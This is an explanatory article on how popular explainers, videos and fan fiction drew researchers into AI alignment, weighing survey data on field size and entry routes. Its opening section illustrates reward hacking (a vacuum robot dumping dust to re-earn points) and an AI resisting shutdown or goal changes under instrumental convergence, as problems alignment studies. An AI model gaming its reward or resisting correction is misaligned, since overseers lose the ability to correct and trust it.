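# Popular explainers and videos that drew technical researchers into AI alignment

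## What alignment is and who was explaining it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. It is the technical core of AI safety, the wider field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Alignment now has research groups, fellowships and conference papers, but for years outsiders learned about it mostly from popular books, blog posts, online videos and fiction. Many of today's researchers first learned about the problem that way. An explainer here is a work that makes a technical argument understandable to people outside the field.

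### The problem and its vocabulary

Suppose engineers who want clean floors train a robot vacuum cleaner by giving it one point for every gram of dust it picks up, because a sensor can weigh dust but can't measure cleanliness. A robot that learns well enough may find that it earns more points by repeatedly tipping its bag out on the carpet and picking the dust up again. The robot isn't faulty, but the engineers rewarded something other than what they wanted, and a more capable robot would find this trick sooner.

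Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. The system scores well on the stated objective but fails the intended task. The cause here is outer misalignment, meaning that the training objective itself is wrong. Inner misalignment is harder to spot because the system learns a different goal even though the objective is right, and that goal happens to earn the same score during training. If the engineers reward clean floors but train the robot only in flats where all the dirt is on rugs, it may learn to seek out rugs. In a house with crumbs on a bare kitchen floor, it would then keep cleaning a spotless rug and leave the crumbs.

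A system is corrigible if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. An ordinary vacuum cleaner is corrigible by default because it has no internal representation of its off switch. A robot that is trained to earn points and can predict what the switch does may resist being switched off, because it can't earn points while it is off.

Two claims from philosophy lie behind the worry that such faults become more dangerous as machines become more capable. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, stated both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can serve any goal. Bostrom argued that even a very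 intelligent machine might not see what is morally right and act on it. Even if moral facts move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

Defining intelligence as planning ability partly settles the matter in advance, since it leaves out wisdom, which some readers would count as part of intelligence. But planning ability is what would make a hostile or careless machine hard to stop, so it is the right thing to ask about. The thesis is also weaker than many people think, because it only concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom noted that it does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal would be easy in practice, and it leaves open which goals a real training process tends to produce.

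The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Bostrom argued that an agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers gave it no attachment to its own existence. He applied the same reasoning to the goal itself. If someone rewrites an agent's goal tomorrow, the agent will stop working towards the one it has today, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This conflicts with corrigibility, since correcting a misaligned system may mean changing its goal.

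Nine years earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had drawn a reassuring conclusion from the same premise. A machine with a friendly top goal would have no reason to stop being friendly, just as a true friend does not set out to become an enemy. By the same reasoning, a machine with a bad goal would have no reason to change it, so it is very important to give the machine the right goal at the start. The argument also assumes an agent with a definite top goal, which Bostrom doubted that humans have. By 2012 he was listing exceptions, including an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

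The 2003 paper also contains the field's most famous thought experiment, the paperclip maximizer. A well-meaning team builds a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) and mistakenly gives it the top goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It has no malice toward anyone, but it would resist any attempt to change its goal. Researchers later revised the story, but it illustrates both of Bostrom's theses and is easy to retell, which is a large part of why it spread so widely.

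### Books, blogs and videos before courses

Few universities taught AI alignment until the late 2010s. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who wrote much of his work as online essays. Many of these essays appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose readers and writers are known in the field as the rationalist community. In Roytburg and Miller's account, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the philosophical worry into a technical agenda by setting out five problems machine-learning researchers could work on, including reward hacking. They also give a large role to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most.

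Institutions also arrived late. A 2025 list of 70 organisations and research groups in technical AI safety gives only five a starting date before 2016: a small independent institute in California, a philosophy-led institute at Oxford, two companies and a single academic. A computer science student who became curious about alignment in 2014 would probably have found no course or supervisor, and read whatever was on the internet or in a bookshop.

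The best-known explainers came in roughly this order.

| Year | Work | Author or maker | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Serial fan fiction |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | Book |
| 2015 | *The AI Revolution* | Tim Urban, on his blog Wait But Why | Two illustrated posts |
| 2015 | *What Happens When Our Computers Get Smarter Than We Are?* | Nick Bostrom | TED talk |
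| From about 2015 | Interviews on the channel Computerphile | Robert Miles | YouTube videos |
| 2016 | *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?* | Sam Harris | TED talk |
| 2016 | *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* | Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, at OpenAI | Blog post with a clip of a boat-racing game |
| 2017 | *3 Principles for Creating Safer AI* | Stuart Russell | TED talk |
| 2017 | *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark | Book |
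| 2017 | *Universal Paperclips* | Frank Lantz | Browser game |
| From 2017 | *Robert Miles AI Safety* | Robert Miles | YouTube channel |
| From 2017 | *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* | Robert Wiblin and colleagues | Podcast |
| 2018 | A list of specification gaming examples | Victoria Krakovna | Online list |
| 2019 | *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | Book |
| 2020 | *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian | Book |
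| From 2020 | *AXRP* | Daniel Filan | Podcast |
| From about 2022 | Videos on AI safety | Rational Animations | Animated YouTube videos |
| 2024 | *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* | Kurzgesagt | Animated YouTube video |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues | Online scenario |
| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Book |
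| 2025–2026 | *AI in Context* | 80,000 Hours | YouTube documentaries |

Relatively few of these people were working machine-learning researchers at the time. Bostrom is a philosopher, Tegmark a physicist, Lantz a game designer and Urban a blogger. Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, is the most prominent exception. The dates also limit which works could have drawn in a given researcher. Someone who took an alignment job in 2016 may have been influenced partly by *Superintelligence* or Urban's posts, but not by the videos on Miles's own channel, which came later.

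### Four effects

People who credit an explainer with bringing someone into alignment may mean any of four things. The weakest is awareness, meaning the person now knows the argument exists. View counts and book sales are evidence of awareness but of very little else.

Concern is the judgement that the danger is real and serious. Awareness does not guarantee concern, since many people know the paperclip story and find it silly. Concern is also now far more common than alignment work. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but this does not mean that they plan to work on alignment themselves.

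An explainer can make people more worried about AI while making them less confident that research by someone with their skills could make headway on the problem. According to Roytburg and Miller's summary, Yudkowsky believes that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. A student who accepts that might reasonably take up political campaigning instead of laboratory work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* probably made the problem seem more tractable, since it gave machine-learning researchers a list of things to try.

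A career switch into paid or full-time alignment work depends on whether anyone is hiring, which no author or video-maker controls. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so organisations look for candidates who need almost no supervision, and talented beginners don't get hired. These were the interviewees' impressions, and MATS has an interest in training newcomers, but other evidence supports their account. A review of the field's hiring in spring 2026 projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, more than three times the best available 2025 estimate of the number of technical jobs.

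An explainer could succeed completely with a reader without leading to a career switch. Someone who did switch, and who remembers a particular video fondly, might have arrived by another route a year later. An explainer's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the person did and what they would have done without it, and a fond memory is poor evidence of how large that effect was.

### How many people do the work

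About 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, according to the estimate behind the list of 70 organisations. Its compiler searched for organisations, visited their websites and estimated the headcount of each. Non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, grew faster, from about 100 people to about 500. The 2025 technical figure is higher than the 484 extrapolated in an earlier version of the estimate, but the headcounts are rough, and part of the gap may come from a longer list of organisations.

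Another estimate gives the 2022 figure some support. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2023) estimated that there were around 400 such people, with a range from 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research, which again gives about 300.

By this estimate, even if a video with a million viewers had recruited every technical safety worker of 2025, it would have moved fewer than one viewer in a thousand into the field. The estimate may be low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the compiler had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so had missed academics who do the same work under another name. He thought his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list.

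Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. The spring review of hiring listed a reliable count among the things its author most wanted to see. The nearest substitute covers only four companies and comes from a March 2026 Bloomberg column, which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figure was too low but declined to supply their own.

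The 373 can't be added to the earlier total because Glass.ai used a much wider definition of safety staff. It counted 119 at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the 2025 estimate. Glass.ai included people who keep systems secure, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, and even participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

Publication counts give an even larger number. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers on safety but not AI ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, leaving out two of the biggest conferences for 2025 because their proceedings were not yet available. The papers came from a broad field, since the search terms covered safety in general and a language model helped decide which papers belonged. Of the 9,634 authors who had written only on the safety side, just 1,233 had two or more papers.

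## What surveys say about how people entered the field

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of alignment researchers how they entered the field. The existing surveys cover neighbouring groups. One covers people whom a large funder thought promising, another covers the effective altruism movement, and a few smaller ones cover people who study alignment or train to work on it.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

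The most detailed evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a programme to grow the effective altruism movement. In autumn 2020 it surveyed people who did, or might do, what it called longtermist priority work. Longtermists care a great deal about the distant future, so many work on dangers that could cut it short. Many respondents worked on risks from advanced AI or planned to. Others had chosen biosecurity or community building, and a substantial fraction hadn't decided.

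The foundation chose its sample by asking well-connected people in these fields to recommend others whose careers looked likely to do a great deal of good, and whose promise had become apparent since mid-2017. Of the 242 people it invited, 217 answered, a high rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours, though a $200 payment may have helped. The sample was still limited to people the advisers knew, and some advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

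Eli Rose, who ran the survey with a colleague, asked respondents to write an "origin story" of a paragraph or two, and then to describe in their own words how they first learned about effective altruism or adjacent ideas. The adjacent ideas were mostly rationality and Bostrom's arguments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Rose read every answer and gave it up to three labels, such as "personal contact" or the name of a website. About 15% of respondents got more than one label, usually because they couldn't say which source came first or had come across several at about the same time.

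Personal contact was the most common label in Open Philanthropy's survey, but applying it involved some awkward choices. If a friend casually recommended Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and the respondent loved it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the story. He used "personal contact" only when the relationship itself was a large part of the influence, and he admitted in a footnote that the distinction might be inconsistent. A looser count of every case in which a one-to-one relationship played any part came to 79 of the 217, or 36%, about ten percentage points more than the strict label.

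For roughly one respondent in ten, the coder's rule determines whether a friend or something the friend passed on is credited, though both may have been necessary. No single person had introduced more than two respondents.

The median respondent was 20 at first exposure, and the median year was 2015. The year is approximate because Rose calculated it from two ages. By that estimate, about half of the respondents first encountered the ideas before Robert Miles had his own channel, before *Human Compatible*, and well before the mass-audience animations. Rose also estimated that people took two to four years after first hearing of the ideas to become someone his advisers would recommend, so a student won over by a video in 2019 would probably have come too late for the sample. So the survey is reasonable evidence about the books and blogs of the early 2010s but weak evidence about video.

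About 4% of respondents first encountered the ideas in a class. All but one of those classes were in philosophy, and the other was in computer science. This fits the late arrival of alignment teaching and suggests that, before then, students were more likely to encounter these ideas in an ethics seminar than in computer science, where the technical work would later happen.

### How much credit went to written works

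Hearing about an idea doesn't determine what someone does years later, so Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. They brainstormed and then chose up to four factors each, which produced 867 entries. Only about 38% of the entries named a specific person, organisation, written work or meeting place. The rest included answers such as "inherent altruism" and "my mom".

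In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose estimates that organisations made up roughly 40% of that 38%, specific people 30%, written works such as books and blogs 15%, and local groups and online forums 10%. Written works were therefore only about 6% of everything respondents listed.

Written works seem to do better on other measures. Rose's team also gave respondents a list of 34 organisations, works and discussion platforms and asked how far each had helped or hindered them, on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". The team converted the answers to points, and on this measure and similar ones, written works got 20–30% of the credit, organisations 60–70%, and groups and platforms 10–20%.

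Most of the gap between 15% and 20–30% arises because the higher range leaves out the influence of specific people. Without the 30% for specific people, the first measure has 65 points left, and written works have 15 of them, or about 23%. The higher range is therefore the share of books and blogs in a total that excludes conversations with friends, teachers and colleagues.

Some of the credit given to organisations also reflects reading. 80,000 Hours scored well on every measure, and many people first encountered it through its website, which covers many topics, including the case for working on AI risk. Other credit to organisations concerns a later stage. OpenAI did especially well when Rose's team gave extra weight to the respondents whose careers the team valued most. OpenAI's own employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased the good they could do.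 That may be true, but it doesn't show how they came to care about the problem.

Credit for written works went mainly to a few authors. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer were among the seven influences that did well across several measures, on a par with whole organisations. The team had thought it plausible that a few influences would be more than a hundred times as important as the rest, but in the points system the best scored about 40 times as much as the worst, and none received more than a tenth of the total.

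Respondents also reported negative effects more often for organisations and works with rationalist ideas than for others, though some of these had a large positive effect overall. The true amount of harm is harder to know because the data, as Rose says, are mainly a record of success stories. Someone whom an essay had put off entirely would not have gone on to a promising career in the field, and so would not have received the questionnaire.

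### The wider effective altruism movement

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is open to far more people than Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, and about ten times as many took it in 2020. The results looked broadly similar where Rose could compare them, and personal contact ranked first in both.

Personal contacts were still the most common source in the 2024 edition of the survey, in which 17.9% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Respondents could choose only one answer, so someone whose friend had sent them an article had to choose between the friend and the article. The researchers also coded 1,196 written accounts by whether the movement had been trying to reach the person. In 31.2% of cases it had, through advertisements, groups, or talks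 and podcasts by prominent members. In another 24%, the person had come across something made by members of the movement that nobody had promoted to them. The remaining 44.8% involved neither, as when a friend brought the subject up.

The biggest change over the decade was the fall in LessWrong's share, from 39.1% of respondents in 2014, when it was the largest source, to single digits in 2024. Over the same period, 80,000 Hours rose from between 3% and 5% to nearly 16%. These are shares of a changing total, so they don't show that fewer people now arrive through LessWrong. The 2014 figure may also partly reflect where the early surveys circulated.

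A survey can overstate the influence of the channels that distribute it. 80,000 Hours sent 18.5% of the 2024 respondents to the questionnaire, and people who follow 80,000 Hours are more likely than others to have discovered the movement through it. When the researchers excluded everyone it had referred, its share as a first source fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and it dropped from second place to third. Excluding respondents referred by the blog Astral Codex Ten cut that blog's share from 8.4% to 4.6%. These corrections also remove people who really did first hear of the movement through those sources, so the true shares probably lie between the original and corrected figures.

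Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* is a more extreme case. It drew on 63 participants in Leaf's own programmes for bright British teenagers, all of whom had already heard of effective altruism. Leaf was one of the most common sources. The result is probably accurate for those 63, but a researcher who surveyed another organisation's teenagers would have found a different organisation near the top.

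These figures are also hard to use as evidence about alignment because many people in effective altruism work on global poverty or animal welfare. Among 2024 respondents who picked a book, article or blog post and gave details, 34.7% mentioned Singer, whose best-known arguments concern poverty and animals, and 18.9% mentioned William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Yudkowsky was the most-mentioned writer on AI, at 3.7%. So the 12.7% for written works mostly reflects the influence of arguments about how to do good in general. Some of those readers will have moved on to AI later, perhaps because of a different explainer. The survey also leaves out machine-learning students who came to alignment through a research paper and never took an interest in effective altruism.

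The 2024 respondents also ticked everything that had been important for getting involved. Of the highly engaged, 60.9% ticked personal contact with other members and 36.1% ticked books, compared with 26.5% and 18.3% of the less engaged. Friends and books may well turn mild interest into commitment, but the same gap would appear if commitment came first, because committed people go to more events, make more friends there and read more.

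### Surveys of people studying alignment

In June and July 2022 Daniel Filan, who makes the podcast *AXRP*, surveyed people about 24 alignment resources, including popular books, research agendas and training camps. Participants selected the ones they had spent more than half an hour with and rated the usefulness of each from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). They also rated how likely they would be to recommend each one to a friend entering the field and to someone already in a paid research job, from 0 (a probability below 20%) to 4 (above 80%).

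Filan had other people promote his survey because respondents who knew he was behind it might have rated his podcast too generously. A fault in the form spoiled the answers of anyone who went back and changed a rating, which left usable ratings from 99 people. Of the people who described themselves, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career and 30 already had paid technical work in alignment, though the survey's groups overlapped.

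The table shows average scores for some of the resources. Filan published only the highest scores in each category, so some entries are upper limits.

| Resource | Usefulness, all respondents | Usefulness, paid researchers | Paid researchers would recommend to newcomers | Newcomers would recommend to newcomers | Paid researchers would recommend to peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp (research training) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 or less |
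| Conversations with researchers at conferences | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 or less | 2.6 or less | 3.7 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (course) | 3.0 | 2.5 or less | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 or less |
| Robert Miles's videos | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| *Superintelligence* | 2.6 | 2.5 or less | 2.8 or less | 2.6 or less | 2.4 or less |
| *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* | 2.6 | 2.5 or less | 3.1 | 2.6 or less | 2.4 or less |
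| *AXRP* | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | 2.5 or less | 2.5 or less | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 or less |

Filan concluded that everyone rated Miles's videos highly, more so than he would have guessed. His figures mostly support this, though people trying to enter the field did not rate the videos among the most useful resources. The videos did best as a recommendation for newcomers, with paid researchers and newcomers both rating them 3.4, behind the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and ahead of every book. By contrast, paid researchers would recommend *AXRP*, a series of long interviews with researchers about their work, to one another but not to beginners. This disappointed Filan, who had hoped it would help people choose a research direction.

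Very few paid researchers rated these resources. Filan also reported a total for each one, which is the average rating multiplied by the number of raters. Dividing the total by the average shows that about eight paid researchers rated *AXRP* for usefulness and no more than seven rated Miles's videos. A couple of different answers would have changed the ranking among paid researchers.

The same division among all respondents shows that the resources reached their totals in different ways. *Superintelligence* had one of the two highest totals because about 64 of the 99 people had read a fair amount of it. About half had watched Miles's videos for more than half an hour. Only about 35 had talked to researchers at conferences, but they valued those conversations more than readers valued the book. Popular works reach more people than conversations do, but the typical reader gets less out of them.

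The recommendations are researchers' informed opinions about what a newcomer should see first, and none of the ratings records what brought anyone into alignment. Someone who was already convinced may find a video extremely useful, and someone recruited by a book ten years ago may now think it dated.

Miles also turns up in a survey that AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people into the field, ran in early 2021. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reanalysed the data, and in its comments one of the organisers said they had shared the questionnaire as widely as they could. She estimated from the timing of the answers that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience. The estimate is rough, and it shows only how people found the questionnaire. They may have learned about alignment elsewhere and subscribed to Miles later.

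Still, the estimate implies that a good part of Miles's audience was far enough along to fill in a form about working in the field. The questions concerned careers, including what stopped people from working on AI safety and what would help them. Respondents from industry mostly wanted information about jobs, internships and fellowships, whereas academics wanted reading lists and project ideas. The organiser recalled that many respondents, somewhere between 20% and 70%, had asked for help that already existed but that they didn't know about. These people already knew about AI safety and were often already concerned about it, but they lacked information that would have been easy to give them.

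In 2022 another group drafted a questionnaire to ask people engaged with AI safety where they had first come across it, what they thought at the time, and which arguments convinced them now. The organisers expected about 100 responses and planned to publish the results. These would have come closest to showing how people entered the field, but they don't seem to be public. Around the same time, the organisers of a series of alignment hackathons mentioned a survey of 70 people on, in effect, what had convinced them, and offered to share the data privately.

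A reader of the draft usefully objected that he had no idea when he first heard about AI safety, because he had picked it up gradually. Open Philanthropy's respondents faced the same difficulty, since they were typically recalling something from about five years earlier. People who can't remember how they first heard of the field may give a plausible guess, and a famous book or a vivid video comes to mind more easily than a passing remark or a forum thread. That would tend to inflate the credit given to well-known explainers, though nobody has measured by how much.

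### Training programmes and the missing comparison

*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, from MATS, covers about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 fellowship. It reports how many kinds of safety activity they had taken part in and how long they had been engaged, but not what first interested them. Training programmes should be well placed to find this out, since they collect long application forms from thousands of people who want to work in the field.

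Its results show that, among people who applied to do research, having known about the problem for longer was only a slight advantage. In pairs of one applicant whom a mentor's team ranked as a serious candidate and one whom no team ranked, the ranked applicant had more years of engagement about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The number of activities predicted ranking little better than chance. The comparison leaves out people who never applied, and many applicants gave no usable answer about years.

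MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Alumni most often named better research skills and a stronger CV as benefits. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are closer to an upper limit on the program's effect than to an average.

It is harder to know what these people would have done otherwise. At the start of its winter 2023–24 fellowship, MATS asked scholars what they would have done without it. In total, 37% said they would probably have been doing independent alignment research, 24% without a mentor and 13% with one. By 2024, 123 participants in BlueDot Impact's 2022 online alignment course worked on AI safety more or less full-time, 18 of whom had already been doing so when the course began. BlueDot estimated that 20 of the other 105 would not have been in the field without the course, and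 that the remaining 85 had merely got there sooner or found better opportunities.

This is BlueDot's own estimate, based on participants' answers and the career plans they had submitted in 2022. It is still a useful caution when judging explainers. The course takes weeks and introduces participants to other people, yet it might have made the difference for only about one in five of those who entered the field after taking it. Many people who credit a half-hour video would presumably have entered the field anyway.

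*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and the engineering course ARENA. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on participants' self-reports.

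Survivorship bias is a problem in these surveys because they don't include a comparison group of people who stayed out of the field. Suppose 40% of alignment researchers had read a certain book before they entered. If 40% of similar students who never went into alignment had read it too, readers were no more likely to enter than anyone else. Even if every answer were honest, a survey of researchers alone couldn't show whether this was the case. MATS noted a smaller version of the problem when it asked alumni what stipend they would have accepted, since it couldn't hear from people who didn't come because the stipend was too low.

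As a remedy, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who scored just above a programme's acceptance cutoff with those who scored just below it, since the two groups probably differ very little. A researcher could check how many people in each group work on AI safety eighteen months later. Any sizeable gap would probably be due to the programme. Most cohorts are too small for this comparison on their own, so programmes would have to pool their data.

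A representative of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, and that whether they would have entered eventually matters less. That is a fair point if the next few years matter most. Likewise, an explainer video that brings someone into alignment two years early is worthwhile even if they would have entered eventually.

This remedy is harder to apply to explainers. Fellowships have rejected applicants just below the cutoff to use for comparison, but anyone can watch a video or borrow a book. To measure an explainer's effect, a researcher would need students who were alike in most respects but happened to differ in whether they came across it. For example, one university's computer science society might screen a documentary that another's did not. Someone would then have to follow both groups for several years, and the groups would have to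 be very large to show a difference because so few people enter the field.

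## Fan fiction and a browser game

The oldest of the well-known explainers, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, contains almost nothing about AI. Yudkowsky published the story online in 122 chapters between 2010 and 2015. Harry's aunt has married an Oxford professor, who raises the boy on science, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts determined to find out by experiment how magic works. According to its Wikipedia article, Yudkowsky wrote the story to promote the rationalist community and the skills he advocated on LessWrong. He published it under the pen name Less Wrong, so the byline gave readers the forum's name.

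### What readers learn from the story

On the train to school, Harry gives Hermione a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a rule, which she has to work out by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each one fits. She tries only sets that follow the pattern she suspects, gets a "yes" every time, and announces the wrong answer. Harry's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. To discover her mistake, she would have had to try a set that she expected to fail.

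Engineers testing a rug-seeking vacuum cleaner could make the same mistake. In a flat with dirty rugs, they can't tell whether the robot is seeking dirt, as they intended, or rugs, so they need to test it somewhere with clean rugs and a dirty floor. Yudkowsky doesn't draw this connection in the chapter, but a reader who remembers the puzzle will probably find inner misalignment easier to understand.

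The fullest account of what the story teaches comes from Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a list of grants for work on humanity's long-term future. Readers watch characters form a hypothesis, make a prediction and drop the hypothesis when the prediction fails. The plot depends on real findings about genetics and human bias, so readers have to understand them to see what will happen next. Yudkowsky also made the plot solvable in advance. Near the end, with Harry surrounded by armed enemies, he gave readers 60 hours to find a way for Harry to survive, and warned that they would otherwise get a shorter and sadder ending.

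Nobody seems to have tested whether people reason any better after reading the fan fiction. Habryka relied on his own judgement and on people he knew.

The story presents Yudkowsky's ideas about AI mostly indirectly. For example, a magic mirror has an inscription that, read backwards, says it shows your "coherent extrapolated volition". This was Yudkowsky's 2004 term for what he thought a superintelligence should aim at, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Readers who don't already know the term will miss the reference. In a 2025 discussion of the story's influence, one participant thought it gave readers some feel for such ideas, but that making them want to act on large problems mattered far more.

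### From the story to alignment

Readers who followed the pen name to LessWrong found hundreds of Yudkowsky's essays. Many covered the same reasoning errors as the story, and others argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be a disaster. Some readers went on to workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that taught these reasoning techniques in person. Habryka credited the workshops with giving many passive followers close friends in the field.

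Habryka also explained why training in reasoning might lead people to alignment in particular. In 2019 it was hard to test the early arguments about AI risk by experiment. To take them seriously, people had to be willing to follow a chain of philosophical reasoning to a strange conclusion, and he thought a community that practised this was more likely to do so. A sceptic could accept all of this and conclude instead that the story attracted people unusually ready to accept arguments without experimental support.

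Prasad, an alignment researcher who gave away copies of the story in India, wondered whether the alignment researchers who mention it are doing useful work or "feeding into some sort of deference cascade", in which people adopt a view because people they respect hold it. He also pointed out that people who arrive this way first learn about alignment through the outlook of Yudkowsky's own research institute. They can later criticise that outlook, but it may shape what they think the problem is.

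### How many people came in through the story

The 2024 EA Survey gives the only published percentage. Of the 111 respondents who said specifically that they had first heard of effective altruism through a book, five (4.5%) named *Methods of Rationality*, the only work of fiction among the most-named books. The true number is higher because other respondents mentioned the story after choosing LessWrong as their source. The figure doesn't show whether any of the five went on to work on AI.

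Open Philanthropy surveyed a group closer to the field and counted the story as a separate category. The share of respondents who came in through LessWrong and the story was somewhat larger than in that year's EA Survey. The timing probably helped, since the typical respondent first encountered the ideas around the time Yudkowsky finished the story.

Rose credited the story rather than the friend who mentioned it, reasoning that anyone could have recommended it but no other book could have taken its place. This argument isn't conclusive, because someone who loved the story might have found LessWrong anyway, through another blog or another friend.

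Habryka wrote that a "substantial number" of the top people in his community had entered after feeling a deep connection to the story, including some grant recipients on the same list and some members of the committee that recommended the grants. He knew these people, so the claim deserves some weight, and it suggests that the story's effect was concentrated among people who became very committed. But he didn't name or count them, and he was writing in support of a grant to buy more copies.

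### Copies for olympiad winners

The $28,000 grant was for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies to about 650 contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg, or roughly $43 per contestant. Habryka recommended it because the contestants were very able and young enough to change their plans. He thought the weakest part of the case was the team, whom he didn't know well. A private donor paid before the fund's parent organisation reached a decision.

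Critics on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, objected that cheaper books covered the movement much more fully. Habryka replied that he wanted able people to think better and to think about the long-term future, and that he didn't want to recruit teenagers into a movement. The olympiad organisers were happy to hand out a good story but would probably have seen the other books as advocacy. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the grant hard to judge as a way of recruiting alignment researchers, since its main supporter said recruitment wasn't the aim.

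It isn't clear whether all the books reached their intended recipients. The 2020 olympiad took place online, according to the Samuel Beatty Fund's *Samuel Beatty EGMO/IMO Reports*, a collection of Canadian contestants' accounts. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up on the people who received a copy.

A larger giveaway was already possible in Russia without the fund's money, because Mikhail Samin had raised money from the public to print 21,000 copies in Russian. Samin calls this the most heavily funded crowdfunding campaign in the country's history. Most of the copies went to the people who had paid for them. In December 2022 he began sending others to winners of Russian and international olympiads in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, some with a copy of Russell's *Human Compatible*.

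In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (2025), Samin wrote that he had contact details for 1,500 recipients, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. The only follow-up had been an email about a summer fellowship to some who were still at school, and a couple of them joined it. He had no time to do more and asked for a Russian-speaking researcher to take over.

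The replies disagreed about whether this was worthwhile. In the EA Forum discussion of the post, one mathematics medallist wrote that reading the story ten years earlier had partly led them into AI safety. Another medallist saw no value in sending it to potential alignment researchers. A third participant claimed anecdotally, without names or a count, that almost everyone of Russian origin who now works on AI safety got into it because of the story. This participant also mentioned an informatics gold medallist who had recently been in touch while taking the engineering course ARENA. In the LessWrong comments, a reader said that seeking out "high-value targets" looked like a cult tactic. Someone replied that capable people should hear about an important problem and decide for themselves whether to work on it.

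Samin's later figures don't settle the matter. *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* (2026) reports that more than half of those who rated HPMOR (the story's usual abbreviation) gave it 10 out of 10. People who gave up early were probably less likely to send in a rating, and a high rating doesn't show that a reader changed careers. Some recipients had also read the story before they asked for a printed copy, so the gift can't have been their first exposure.

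Samin could learn much more by offering the book to a random half of next year's winners and asking all of them, some years later, what they were doing. The other half could still read the story free online, so he would learn the effect of the offer rather than of the book. He needs to know the effect of the offer because he has several thousand copies left over.

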